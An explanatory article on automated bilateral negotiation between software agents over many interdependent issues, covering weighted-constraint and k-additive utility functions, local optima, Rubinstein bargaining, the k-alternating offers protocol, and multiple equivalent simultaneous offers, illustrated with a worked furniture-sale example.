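# Bilateral automated negotiation with interdependent issues when the utility function can only be partly explored

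## Two agents, many issues and a utility function too large to enumerate

Automated negotiation is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computer programs bargain on behalf of people or organisations. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues define negotiation as the process by which a group of agents reach a mutually acceptable agreement on some matter. They use "agent" to mean a program that acts on its own within some environment to meet the objectives its designers gave it. Bilateral negotiation involves two agents, which may bargain over price alone or over a package of terms such as price, quality, delivery date and penalties for lateness. Jennings and colleagues write that a package can include hundreds of terms. Large packages are especially hard to negotiate when the value of one term depends on the others. An agent may then face more possible packages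 than it could ever check against its own preferences, while knowing nothing about the other side's preferences.

Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains*, set the problem at a trade fair. Each vendor has a PC in the booth and each visitor carries a phone. Both devices run a negotiating agent and communicate over Bluetooth, so a visitor's agent can bargain with the agents of nearby vendors. The agents exchange offers until one of them accepts or leaves. If the resulting deal meets a set threshold for both sides, and is among the best the visitor can get from the vendors in range, the agents notify their owners. The deal is not binding, so the visitor can go to the booth to negotiate further or decide not to pursue it.

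Both agents know which terms are open and what values each term can take. Each also has a model of its owner's preferences, which the owner supplies beforehand, for instance through a questionnaire. Neither agent knows the other's preferences, the worst deal the other would accept, or how long it will keep bargaining. In *A Decentralized Model for Multi-Attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, Lai, Sycara and Li (2008) add that neither knows how the other chooses its offers.

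### Offers, utilities and good deals

In an example from Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues, a buyer wants chairs and tables from a furniture seller. The deal has three issues, or items to settle: the price level, the chair model and the table model. Each issue takes a whole number from 0 to 9. An offer is a proposed deal with one value for every issue, so (1, 2, 1) means price level 1, chair model 2 and table model 1. The outcome space is the set of all possible offers, and here it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 members.

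A utility function gives an agent's value for each offer. The buyer's function in this example is a list of weighted constraints, each of which gives an offer points if its values fall within stated ranges. A price level of 0 or 1 earns 100 points. A chair from models 0 to 3 together with a table from models 0 to 3 earns 30, because those models go well together. The offer (1, 2, 1) scores 130. Dividing by the buyer's maximum score of 160 puts every offer on a scale from 0 to 1, where (1, 2, 1) is 0.81. The seller has a different list with a maximum of 195 points.

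Each agent also has a reservation utility, the lowest utility at which it will accept a deal, and a deadline, the round after which it stops negotiating. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues assume both are private, so an agent that receives a poor offer cannot tell whether the other side is near its limit or has barely begun to concede.

Four of the thousand offers are enough to show what makes a deal good for the pair. Their utilities are calculated from the two point lists and rounded.

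| Offer (price, chair, table) | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 6) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| (1, 1, 7) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Nobody should settle on (1, 1, 7), since both sides do better with (1, 2, 1). Moving between any two of the other three offers helps one side and hurts the other. These three form the Pareto frontier of this small set, the outcomes that cannot be improved for one agent without making the other worse off. Pareto efficiency alone does not determine which of them to choose. One common choice is the Nash point, the outcome with the highest product of the two utilities, taking no deal as zero for both. Here it is (1, 2, 1), which is also a Nash point of the full thousand-offer space. The product falls when either utility is very low, so the Nash point tends to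 avoid lopsided deals such as (1, 1, 6), which is perfect for the buyer and poor for the seller.

Neither agent could draw up this table, because each can fill in only its own utility column. A researcher who has both utility functions can use the frontier and the Nash point to judge, after the negotiation, how good a deal the agents reached.

### The growth of the outcome space

With ten values per issue, every added issue multiplies the number of offers by ten. Four issues give 10^4 offers, ten give 10^10 and fifty give 10^50. How many of these offers a real device can explore depends on how fast it can compute the utility of one offer, a step called a utility evaluation.

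The trade-fair prototype gives a rough estimate of evaluation speed. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues ran it on a phone with a 1 GHz processor and 576 MB of memory, bargaining with an agent on a 2 GHz PC. Before bargaining began, a search that produced 128 new offers in each of 100 generations took 0.264 seconds. If each new offer required one evaluation, the search made about 50,000 evaluations a second. The table below uses this rate and, for comparison, an optimistic one billion a second. The memory column assumes four bytes per utility and a fixed order of offers, so each utility's position in the list identifies its offer.

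| Ten-valued issues | Offers | Time at 50,000 per second | Time at a billion per second | Memory for the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^4 | 0.2 seconds | 0.00001 seconds | 40 kB |
| 7 | 10^7 | 3.3 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 40 MB |
| 10 | 10^10 | 2.3 days | 10 seconds | 40 GB |
| 50 | 10^50 | 6 × 10^37 years | 3 × 10^33 years | 4 × 10^50 bytes |

The phone can't enumerate every offer for ten issues, though a fast server could do so in seconds. The list of utilities alone would take about seventy times the phone's memory. Storing the offers as well, at the four bytes per issue value that Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues assume in their memory estimate, would bring the total to 440 GB. The device also has to start again whenever its owner's preferences change, and the same researchers point out that this may happen before it finishes. With fifty issues, better hardware makes no practical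 difference, because a billion machines each evaluating a billion offers a second would still need about 3 × 10^24 years.

These estimates assume that each evaluation is quick, which is not always true. Dave de Jonge is particularly interested in utility functions that have no explicit formula and whose values come from solving hard, time-consuming problems. His textbook, *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), gained a chapter on large and complex domains in November 2026. If a haulage firm had to re-plan its routes to learn what each contract is worth, and the planning took one second, evaluating even the four-issue space would take almost three hours.

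The number of possible offers would not matter much if the issues were independent. Much of the literature assumes a linear additive utility function, in which each value of each issue has its own score and the utility of an offer is the weighted sum of these scores. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020), for example, uses this model. With ten issues of ten values each, such a function has a hundred scores and ten weights, and an agent can find its best offer by choosing the best value for each issue separately, without searching the 10^10 combinations.

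Interdependence removes that shortcut. In the furniture case, table model 6 adds 60 points to the buyer's score when it comes with chair model 1, 20 points with chair model 8 and nothing with chair model 5. Table 6 therefore has no value by itself that an agent could look up. An agent that improves its offer one issue at a time can also get stuck at a combination that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists.

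### Evaluation, storage and the unknown opponent

Three different shortages are at work here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The agent does not have time to evaluate every offer. A phone that evaluates 50,000 offers a second covers three million in a minute, or 0.03 per cent of a ten-issue space.

The agent lacks the memory to store every offer, but with enough time it could evaluate all 10^10 and keep only the best thousand. However, an offer discarded early for its mediocre utility may be the compromise the agent needs near its deadline.

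The agent does not know the opponent's preferences and cannot learn them by computing its own utility function. In the furniture case, exactly 56 of the thousand offers give the buyer the same utility as the Nash point, 0.81, so the buyer has no reason to prefer one of them to another. The seller's utility for these offers ranges from 0.18 to 0.69, and only two of them reach 0.69. Even with a complete table of its own utilities, the buyer's agent would have no evidence of which two these are except what the seller's agent offers, accepts and refuses.

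The agent can compute the exact utility of any single offer, but it does not know where in the space the good offers lie, how many there are, or whether the best one it has found is close to the best there is. It therefore has a search problem, and each evaluation it uses in one region leaves one fewer for the others. An agent that is uncertain about its owner's preferences has a different problem, which is to learn them. In *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, for example, the agent receives only partial preferences from the user and has to estimate the utility function from them.

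When a utility function is too large to enumerate, agents usually rely on approximation. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) gives an exact analysis of bargaining for a class of additive utilities, but notes that with nonlinear utilities, making trade-offs between issues becomes a global optimisation problem that only approximation methods can solve. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) still describes finding Pareto-efficient agreements as computationally challenging, especially where issues are interdependent.

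### Protocol, strategy and the missing mediator

Jennings and colleagues describe negotiation as a distributed search through a space of possible agreements, with each issue as one dimension. The agents steer the search with their offers.

The protocol is the set of rules for who may send a message, when, and of what kind. In the classic alternating-offers protocol, the agents take turns and send one offer each. *A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Lai, Sycara and Li, 2008) introduced the k-alternating protocol, which lets an agent send up to k offers per turn and which Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues adopted. The strategy is everything an agent decides within those rules, including which offers to send, how quickly to lower its demands, when to accept and when to walk away. At the fair, the organisers would set the protocol for everyone,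 while a furniture seller and a visitor could install agents with different strategies.

How much the strategy matters depends on the protocol. Jennings and colleagues point to auctions designed so that a bidder can do no better than bid up to its true limit. The alternating-offers protocol does not make the best strategy obvious in this way. Game theory can in principle be used to look for the best strategy against a rational opponent, but the number of strategies and interactions to consider grows exponentially, and Jennings and colleagues conclude that finding an optimal strategy is in general computationally intractable. Designers therefore rely on heuristics, which tend to work but are not guaranteed to be optimal.

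The protocol also determines how much the agents can learn about each other. If an agent may only accept or reject, the proposer learns that an offer failed but not why, and can do little more than try another. A counter-offer doesn't explain the rejection either, but it is more useful because it identifies a specific outcome that the other agent likes.

A third-party mediator might spare the agents much of this searching by taking information from both and looking for a deal on their behalf. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues describe one design in which the mediator drafts packages and the agents vote on them, and another in which each agent reports ranges of values it would accept and the mediator looks for an overlap. Most earlier work on interdependent issues relied on a mediator of some kind.

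They object on practical grounds that visitors enter and leave all the time, and every pair of agents would need a mediator that both trust. In a shopping mall full of competing vendors, it is hard to say who that should be. Trust matters because the mediator learns things that each side would rather hide from the other, such as which deals it would accept. The argument is weaker for the trade fair, where the organisers already set the communication rules and could also run a mediating service, although visitors might doubt their neutrality because the exhibitors pay for the booths. It is stronger where two agents meet with no institution involved, which is the situation Lai and colleagues designed their model for. Their model has no mediator, and each agent has only its own utility function and the other's offers to guide it.

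## Utility functions with interdependent, many-valued issues

In the furniture case, only the seller's preferences, not the buyer's, are easy to search, because every price level, chair model and table model earns the seller a fixed number of points, whatever else the offer contains. The table below gives these scores, calculated by adding up the fourteen entries in the seller's list from Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues.

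| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Chair model | 10 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Table model | 60 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The seller's utility for an offer is the sum of one score from each row. The maximum of 195 points comes from price level 8 or 9, chair 1, 2, 8 or 9, and table 1. The seller's agent finds this maximum by comparing 30 scores instead of 1,000 offers.

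This is an additive function. With N issues, the general form is

U(s) = w₁v₁(s₁) + w₂v₂(s₂) + … + w_N v_N(s_N),

where sᵢ is the value of issue i in the offer, vᵢ(sᵢ) is the score for that value and wᵢ is the weight of the issue. In the seller's case every weight is 1. If two offers differ only in issue i, all the other terms cancel, and the difference in utility is wᵢ times the difference in scores. The best value for an issue is therefore the same in every offer, which is why an agent can choose each value separately.

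This works even if the scores don't rise or fall steadily, but the agent has to try every value of each issue. A search that moved only to the next table model up or down could stop at model 4, worth 35 points, because models 3 and 5 are both worth less. It would then miss model 1, which is worth 90 points.

### Weighted constraints

Adding up a separate score for each issue fails when the choice on one issue changes the value of another. Ito, Hattori and Klein (2007), in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, give the example of engineers negotiating over a car's design, who cannot just add the value of the carburettor to the value of the engine. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues credit these three researchers with the weighted-constraint model, and use it for the furniture case and for their experiments.

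If each issue is an axis, the ranges in a constraint enclose a box. Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues, in *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, accordingly call the boxes weighted hypercubes. The utility of an offer is the total of the points for all the boxes that contain it:

U(s) = Σ v_l, summed over every constraint l whose box contains s.

A constraint's order is the number of issues it restricts. A constraint of order two adds utility only if the values of both issues fall within its ranges, which is how the model represents interdependence.

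The buyer has eleven constraints. Three restrict only the price, giving 100 points for levels 0 and 1, 50 for levels 2 to 4, and 25 for levels 5 to 7. The other eight restrict the chair and the table together.

| Chair models | Table models | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0–3 | 30 |
| 0–3 | 5–6 | 50 |
| 0–3 | 6–9 | 10 |
| 4–6 | 0–3 | 30 |
| 4–5 | 4–5 | 20 |
| 4–5 | 8–9 | 10 |
| 7–9 | 2–4 | 50 |
| 7–9 | 6–8 | 20 |

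Boxes can overlap, so chair 1 with table 6 earns 60 points. The seller's function also consists of constraints, but all fourteen have order one, so it is additive.

Three offers show how the two functions work.

| Offer (price, chair, table) | Buyer's points | Buyer's utility | Seller's points | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 6) | 100 + 50 + 10 = 160 | 1.00 | 20 + 25 + 25 = 70 | 0.36 |
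| (1, 7, 3) | 100 + 50 = 150 | 0.94 | 20 + 5 + 30 = 55 | 0.28 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 100 + 30 = 130 | 0.81 | 20 + 25 + 90 = 135 | 0.69 |

Weighted constraints can represent any utility function over whole-number issues, because a box can be as small as a single offer. In the worst case, this takes as many boxes as there are offers. Fewer boxes are needed when neighbouring values are worth about the same, as with a buyer who likes any chair from models 0 to 3. A buyer who wants each of ten chairs with its own matching table requires ten boxes, each containing one combination. Aydoğan and colleagues also allow negated constraints, which add their points when the offer lies outside the box.

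### Local optima

The offer (1, 7, 3) is a local optimum of the buyer's function, meaning that no change to a single issue improves it. The price is already in the best range. With table 3, chairs 7 to 9 are worth 50 points and all other chairs are worth 30. With chair 7, tables 2 to 4 are worth 50 points, tables 6 to 8 are worth 20 and the rest are worth nothing. To reach (1, 1, 6), which is worth ten points more, the agent has to change both the chair and the table. Changing the chair first lowers the score from 150 to 130, and changing the table first lowers it to 120.

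Seventeen other offers are also worth 150 points. All eighteen combine price level 0 or 1 with a chair from 7 to 9 and a table from 2 to 4. An agent that accepts changes of equal value can move among them, but none is one change away from a better offer.

Whether a search ends up there depends on where it starts. Suppose the agent chooses the best price, then the best chair for the current table, then the best table for that chair, and repeats these steps until nothing improves. It reaches 160 points if it starts with table 5 or 6, but stops at 150 if it starts with table 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8, which appear in half of all offers. With the other three tables, the result depends on how it breaks ties.

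The loss in this example is small, at ten points out of 160, but it can be larger with more issues. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, measured it for contracts with 100 clauses, each either in or out. A mediator repeatedly changed a randomly chosen clause of the current contract and kept the change only if both agents gained from it. This search reached an average of 98 per cent of the best possible total utility when the clauses were independent, and 87 per cent when they depended on each other in pairs.

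With independent clauses, neither agent's own function has a local optimum, so the 2 per cent shortfall must have another cause, most likely the rule that both agents have to gain. The same rule also affects the 87 per cent result. The experiment therefore shows that interdependence makes one-change-at-a-time search worse, but it doesn't measure how far a single agent would fall short when searching only its own function.

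### Influence matrices, k-additive functions and utility graphs

Klein and colleagues represent each agent's preferences with an influence matrix, H, which has a row and a column for every clause. The cell Hᵢⱼ holds the points, positive or negative, that the agent receives when clauses i and j are both in the contract. The cells on the diagonal hold the value of each clause by itself. With Sᵢ equal to 1 if clause i is in and 0 if it is out, the utility of a contract is

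U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ.

*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* gives 10,000 as the maximum number of pairwise dependencies among 100 issues. This is the number of cells in a 100-by-100 matrix, which counts each pair twice and also pairs each issue with itself. There are 4,950 distinct pairs.

An influence matrix has no place for an effect that appears only when three clauses occur together. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Multiagent resource allocation in k-additive domains*, use a form that does, for agents that value bundles of indivisible items. A utility function is k-additive if the utility of a bundle R is a sum of coefficients over the subsets T of R, and only subsets of at most k items have non-zero coefficients:

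u(R) = Σ α_T over all T ⊆ R, with α_T = 0 whenever T has more than k items.

This k is unrelated to the number of offers per turn in the k-alternating protocol. The coefficient α_T is the extra value of having all the items in T together, beyond what its smaller subsets already contribute. With k = 1, the items are independent. An influence matrix gives a 2-additive function. If k equals the number of items, the form can represent every utility function, but it may need a coefficient for every subset. For ten items, the maximum is 11 coefficients with k = 1, 56 with k = 2 and 1,024 with k = 10. Chevaleyre and colleagues expect a small k to be reasonable in many applications, because the larger a bundle is, the harder it is for an agent to estimate what the whole bundle adds.

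A utility graph shows which items depend on which. Robu, Somefun and La Poutré (2005), in *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs*, give an example with four items. A buyer values item 1 at $7 and item 2 at $5, but the two together are worth $5 less than the sum. Item 2 is worth an extra $4 with item 3 and an extra $4 with item 4. With xᵢ equal to 1 if the buyer gets item i and 0 otherwise,

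u = 7x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₁x₂ + 4x₂x₃ + 4x₂x₄.

The graph has a point for each item and a line for each pair with a joint effect. Its three lines all meet at item 2. Items 1 and 3 have no line between them, but they still affect each other indirectly because both influence whether item 2 is worth including.

Even this small function produces a local optimum once the seller's costs are included. If each item costs the seller $2, a sale of item 1 alone creates a joint gain of $5. Adding any one item reduces the gain to $3, and removing item 1 reduces it to zero. A sale of items 2, 3 and 4 would create a joint gain of $7.

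For larger groups, Robu and colleagues store a table with a value for every combination of the items in a cluster. The table doubles with each added item, and they limit clusters to four items. The graph does not show whether three mutually connected items have one joint effect or three separate pairwise effects. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* removes this ambiguity with a hypergraph, in which an edge can join three or more issues and has its own weight. Both works use the graph to divide the search into smaller parts.

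All of these works define their utility functions over yes/no issues, although Robu and colleagues add a price that can take any value. Of the representations described so far, only weighted constraints can directly represent ten price levels or ten chair models.

### Coding a many-valued issue as yes/no variables

One could try to get around the restriction by replacing a ten-valued issue with ten yes/no variables, one per value. For price level 1, the first variable is yes and the other nine are no. A deal has exactly one price, so exactly one variable must be yes, and only ten of the 1,024 possible combinations are valid. The three furniture issues become 30 variables with about a billion combinations, only 1,000 of which are valid offers.

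The exactly-one rule is awkward to write as a utility function. Chevaleyre and colleagues consider a function that assigns 1 to every single-item bundle and 0 to all others. They prove that its k-additive form needs a non-zero coefficient for every non-empty subset, which means 1,023 coefficients for ten variables.

A penalty needs far fewer terms. The designer can subtract M(x₀ + x₁ + … + x₉ − 1)² from the utility, where M is larger than any gain the agent could make by breaking the rule. This expands to a constant, ten single-variable terms and 45 pair terms. However, changing any one variable in a valid offer leaves the deal with no price or two prices, so the offer loses M points. Every valid offer is therefore a local optimum for a search that changes one variable at a time, as Klein and colleagues' mediator does. To reach another valid offer, the search has to change two variables together,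 which is the same as changing the original ten-valued issue.

Links between issues also require many terms. There are 100 combinations of a chair model and a table model, and each can need its own pair term. In the buyer's function, 74 of these combinations earn points, so a direct translation turns eight constraints into 74 pair terms. The number of terms rises steeply with the number of issues a constraint involves. A constraint that allows four values for each of seven issues covers 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and each becomes a product of seven variables.

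Encoding each value as a binary number would reduce the number of variables, since four digits are enough for ten values. But a link between two issues would then involve eight variables and could need coefficients for groups of up to eight. Similar codes could also represent very different values, since changing one digit can turn price level 1 into level 9.

It is simpler to keep the ten-valued issues and use bigger tables. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* describes an extension to several discrete levels as fairly straightforward, which seems right for the representation. The furniture buyer's graph would have one line, between chair and table, with a table of 100 values, and price would stand alone with a list of ten. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues are right that the published models handle only yes/no issues, but the underlying idea also works for issues with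 more values. The practical limit is table size, since a table for four connected issues has 16 entries if the issues are yes/no and 10,000 if each has ten values.

### What makes a function hard to search

The difficulty of searching a weighted-constraint function depends largely on how many constraints it has, how many issues each constraint restricts, and how wide a range of values each constraint allows for those issues.

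Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues generated random functions with four to seven issues for their experiments. Each function has five constraints of every order, from one up to the number of issues, so a seven-issue function has 35. A constraint allows three, four or five neighbouring values out of ten for each issue it restricts. It is worth a random number of points between 0 and 100 times its order. These settings imply the following averages.

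| Order of the constraint | Average share of offers inside the box | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50 |
| 2 | 16% | 100 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 200 |
| 7 | 0.16% | 350 |

The constraints worth the most points thus tend to have the smallest boxes. If an order-seven constraint allows four values per issue, an agent picking offers at random needs about 610 tries on average to land inside its box. An offer with six of the seven values in range earns no more from the constraint than an offer with none. Wider ranges make a box easier to find. A range that covers all ten values no longer restricts its issue, so the constraint's order falls by one.

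Klein and colleagues write that in functions like their influence matrices, the highest peaks also tend to be the widest, which favours a search that simply keeps moving to better contracts. A search method that works well on influence matrices could therefore do worse on random constraints, where the largest rewards are often in narrow boxes.

Adding constraints can create more local optima, because a peak can form wherever a group of boxes all overlap. The buyer's best offers, for example, lie where three boxes overlap. But adding constraints also leaves less of the space empty, which helps because an agent in an empty region has no information about which way to go.

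Aydoğan and colleagues tested five of the best agents from a 2014 negotiation competition on utility functions with 1, 10, 50 or 100 constraints. All five reached deals closer to the Pareto frontier, on average, with 50 constraints than with 1 or 10, but ended further from it with 50 issues than with 10. These distances are only a rough guide to how hard the functions were to search, because some of the shortfall must come from bargaining with an opponent whose preferences are unknown. With two issues there are 100 offers, few enough for an agent to check them all, yet the agents' average distance from the frontier ranged from 0.08 to 0.38.

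How densely the issues depend on each other also matters, and *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* suggests that it probably matters more than the number of issues. An agent can split a graph with few links into parts and search them almost separately, but it usually cannot do this when nearly every issue is linked to every other. The random functions of Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues are at the dense extreme, since each includes five constraints that involve every issue.

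Real preferences may be much sparser. *Using utility graphs* calls it highly unlikely that real utility graphs are close to fully connected, and Chevaleyre and colleagues' point about large bundles is also a reason to expect low-order effects. But the tests in *Using utility graphs* and in Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues' work used randomly generated functions, so they cannot show how interdependent real buyers' and sellers' preferences are. Sparsity also helps an agent only if it knows which issues are linked. Otherwise, it has to learn about its utility function by evaluating one offer at a time.

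## The alternating-offers protocol with several offers per round

The alternating-offers protocol comes from game theory. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players dividing a pie of size 1. One player proposes a division, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection they swap roles, and they continue until one of them accepts. Both players prefer to agree sooner. In the version with discounting, a share x that arrives one round later is worth d₁x to player 1 and d₂x to player 2. The discount factors d₁ and d₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a more patient player has a higher one. Both players know both factors, and there is no limit on the number of rounds.

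### The first mover's share

If player 2 threatens to reject anything below 60 per cent, and player 1 believes the threat, player 1 does best to offer 60 per cent. Threats like this could make almost any division an equilibrium. Rubinstein excluded empty threats by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply to the other's at every point in the game, even at points the players never reach. When the players discount future payoffs, this requirement leaves only one possible division.

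An indifference argument finds it. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 1 offers the least that player 2 will accept. By rejecting, player 2 could become the proposer and keep y one round later, which is worth d₂y now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that amount:

1 − x = d₂y.

The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes:

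1 − y = d₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

With d₁ = d₂ = 0.9, the first mover's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, which leaves 0.474 for player 2. Player 2 could reject the offer and keep 0.526 in the next round, but that is worth only 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 now. Player 2 therefore gains nothing by waiting, and the players agree at once. If player 2 is less patient, with d₂ = 0.8, the first mover's share rises to 0.714. If both discount factors are 0.99, the share is 0.503.

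Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting. If player 1's cost is lower, player 1 gets the whole pie, however small the difference. A player therefore needs to know the other's costs precisely to work out the equilibrium.

The agents at the trade fair are in a different position in several respects.

| Rubinstein's game | Agents with large utility functions |
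|---|---|
| There is one divisible good, so each player's share fixes the other's. | There are many issues, and an agent's own utility for an offer does not tell it what the offer is worth to the other side. |
| Each player knows the other's preferences and discount factor. | Preferences and reservation utilities are private. |
| Bargaining can go on for ever. | Each agent has a private deadline. |
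| The players can work out the best strategy without effort. | Each agent can evaluate only a small part of its own utility function. |

Changing one of these assumptions can overturn the result. Sandholm and Vulkan, in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, found that when deadlines are private, rational agents never agree on a split that gives both of them something. An offer to share suggests an early deadline, so the recipient does better by waiting. In most cases, an agent's discount factor has no effect on its share under private deadlines, whereas in Rubinstein's formula the two discount factors determine the split.

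Researchers who design software agents often avoid equilibrium analysis for this reason. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (Pittl, Mach and Schikuta, 2025) covers agents that bargain over the terms of cloud-computing services. It excludes game-theoretic approaches because they often assume public information about the other side, which is unrealistic in that market. The k-alternating protocol keeps Rubinstein's turn-taking, but his formula cannot predict what deal the agents will reach.

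### The rules with up to k offers

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues set out the protocol in rounds. One agent, the initiator, moves first in every round.

1. The initiator accepts one of the offers it received in the previous round, leaves the negotiation, or sends up to k different offers. In the first round it has nothing to accept.
2. The other agent accepts one of the offers it has just received, leaves, or sends up to k different offers of its own.
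3. If neither has accepted or left, the initiator begins a new round.

The negotiation ends with a deal if an agent accepts an offer, or without one if an agent leaves. Lai and colleagues count periods rather than rounds. Only one agent proposes in each period, so two periods make one round.

An agent can accept only offers from the latest batch. To return to an offer it rejected earlier, it can propose the same package itself. The opponent should still be willing to accept that package if it has only lowered its demands since.

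In Rubinstein's game, the proposer would gain nothing by making a second offer in the same turn, because the recipient would choose the larger share. When there are several issues, two offers can be worth the same to the proposer but very different amounts to the recipient. The proposer can then let the recipient choose between them without losing utility.

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues illustrate the protocol with k = 3. The initiator sends three offers, the other agent replies with three, the initiator sends two more, and the other agent accepts one of them. The exchange below follows this pattern for the furniture case. Suppose the buyer first makes offers worth 0.94, then drops to 0.81, the next level down in its utility function. The seller first asks for 0.90 but, by the second round, accepts any offer worth at least 0.60.

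| Round | Sender | Offer (price, chair, table) | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | (1, 7, 3) | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 1 | Buyer | (1, 1, 5) | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 1 | Buyer | (1, 8, 4) | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 1 | Seller | (6, 1, 1) | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Seller | (7, 9, 1) | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Seller | (8, 6, 1) | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Buyer | (1, 5, 1) | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Buyer | (1, 2, 1) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

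The seller accepts (1, 2, 1), the better of the two for it. The buyer is equally happy with either.

The buyer's second batch shows how several offers can reveal preferences. The seller's three offers have different prices and different chairs, but all include table 1. If the seller had sent only (6, 1, 1), the buyer could not have told whether the price, the chair or the table mattered most. The seller has to include table 1 at this utility level because its best offer without it is worth only 0.85.

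### What the extra offers gain and cost

The furniture case also gives a rough measure of the gain. The 56 offers worth 0.81 to the buyer form an iso-utility set, which is a set of offers whose utility for an agent is at or close to a given level. Six of them are worth at least 0.60 to the seller, and all six include table 1. The table below gives the chance that a batch contains at least one of these six if the buyer picks distinct offers at random, either from all 56 or from only the 14 that include table 1.

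| Offers in the batch | Picked from all 56 | Picked from the 14 with table 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 43% |
| 3 | 29% | 85% |
| 10 | 71% | 100% |

Sending more offers and learning from the seller's offers both raise the chance of success, and Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues name both as advantages of the protocol. The gain depends on how the agent picks its offers, and real agents do not pick at random. Lai and colleagues' agents choose one offer close to the opponent's best offer and draw the others from its neighbourhood. Offers that are near each other tend to succeed or fail together, so the second and third add less than the table suggests. Such offers are also weaker evidence about preferences, since they may share a value only because of how the agent chose them.

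Larger batches take more computation because the sender has to find k offers worth sending and the recipient has to evaluate them all. At the phone's estimated 50,000 evaluations a second, receiving ten offers instead of one adds no noticeable delay. If each evaluation required a second of route planning, the nine extra offers would add nine seconds to every turn.

Messages also become longer. At four bytes per issue value, an offer with ten issues takes 40 bytes and a batch of ten takes 400. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues expect the protocol to save bandwidth because agents that learn more per turn may agree sooner. That is plausible over Bluetooth, where every message has some fixed overhead. But if we count only the offers' data, batches of ten save bandwidth only when the agents need less than a tenth as many turns.

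The information in a batch can also help the opponent bargain harder. Once the buyer suspects that the seller badly wants to sell table 1, it could refuse that table until the price comes down. The seller can likewise see that all three of the buyer's first offers have price level 1. An opponent that knows every batch comes from a single iso-utility set also learns that the three packages in a batch are worth the same to the sender. In Lai and colleagues' model, neither agent knows the other's strategy, so the opponent can only guess whether they are.

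### Multiple equivalent offers between people

Human negotiators use a similar technique called multiple equivalent simultaneous offers. The Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator's Dilemma* describes a manager who wants to hire a candidate and offers a choice of three packages that are worth the same to the manager. The first pays $100,000, with one remote day a week and a three-year contract. The second pays $95,000, with one remote day and a two-year contract, and the third pays $90,000, with two remote days and a one-year contract. If the candidate prefers the second package but finds its salary too low, the manager learns that salary matters more to the candidate than remote work or the length of the contract.

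Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*, ran six experiments comparing this approach with offering a single package. People who opened with several offers got better outcomes for themselves, and the two sides together also did better. One reason is that recipients saw a choice of offers as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement, an impression that programs following fixed bargaining rules don't form. The other reason is that a set of offers is more likely than a single one to include a good starting point for the recipient, which should also be true for software.

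In its account of the research, the Program on Negotiation reports that recipients of several packages gained slightly less than recipients of a single first offer. It adds that two packages worked about as well as three, and warns that a longer list could overwhelm the other side. A program can easily compare a hundred offers, so computation and disclosure are more likely to limit k. How much k matters between two software agents is a question for the experiments with limited sampling.

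*Alternate Strategies for a Win-Win Seeking Agent in Agent-Human Negotiations* (Yang, Singhal and Xu, 2012) tested the technique in an experiment where 110 pairs, each consisting of a program and a person, negotiated an online purchase with four issues. It compared simultaneous equivalent offers with one offer at a time, and delayed acceptance with immediate acceptance. The proposed strategies raised the agreement rate and the individual and joint utilities, and brought outcomes closer to the Pareto frontier. People's impressions of the agent remained positive.

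*Offer with Choices and Accept with Delay*, by Yang, Singhal and Xu, separates the two effects in what appears to be the same experiment. Simultaneous offers significantly improved the efficiency of the settlement and the buyers' own assessments. Delayed acceptance brought the deals significantly closer to the Nash point. The study therefore supports sending several offers to make deals more efficient, but gives no reason to expect that this alone makes them more balanced. An even split across the four combinations of strategies would put only about 27 pairs in each, too few to detect small differences reliably.

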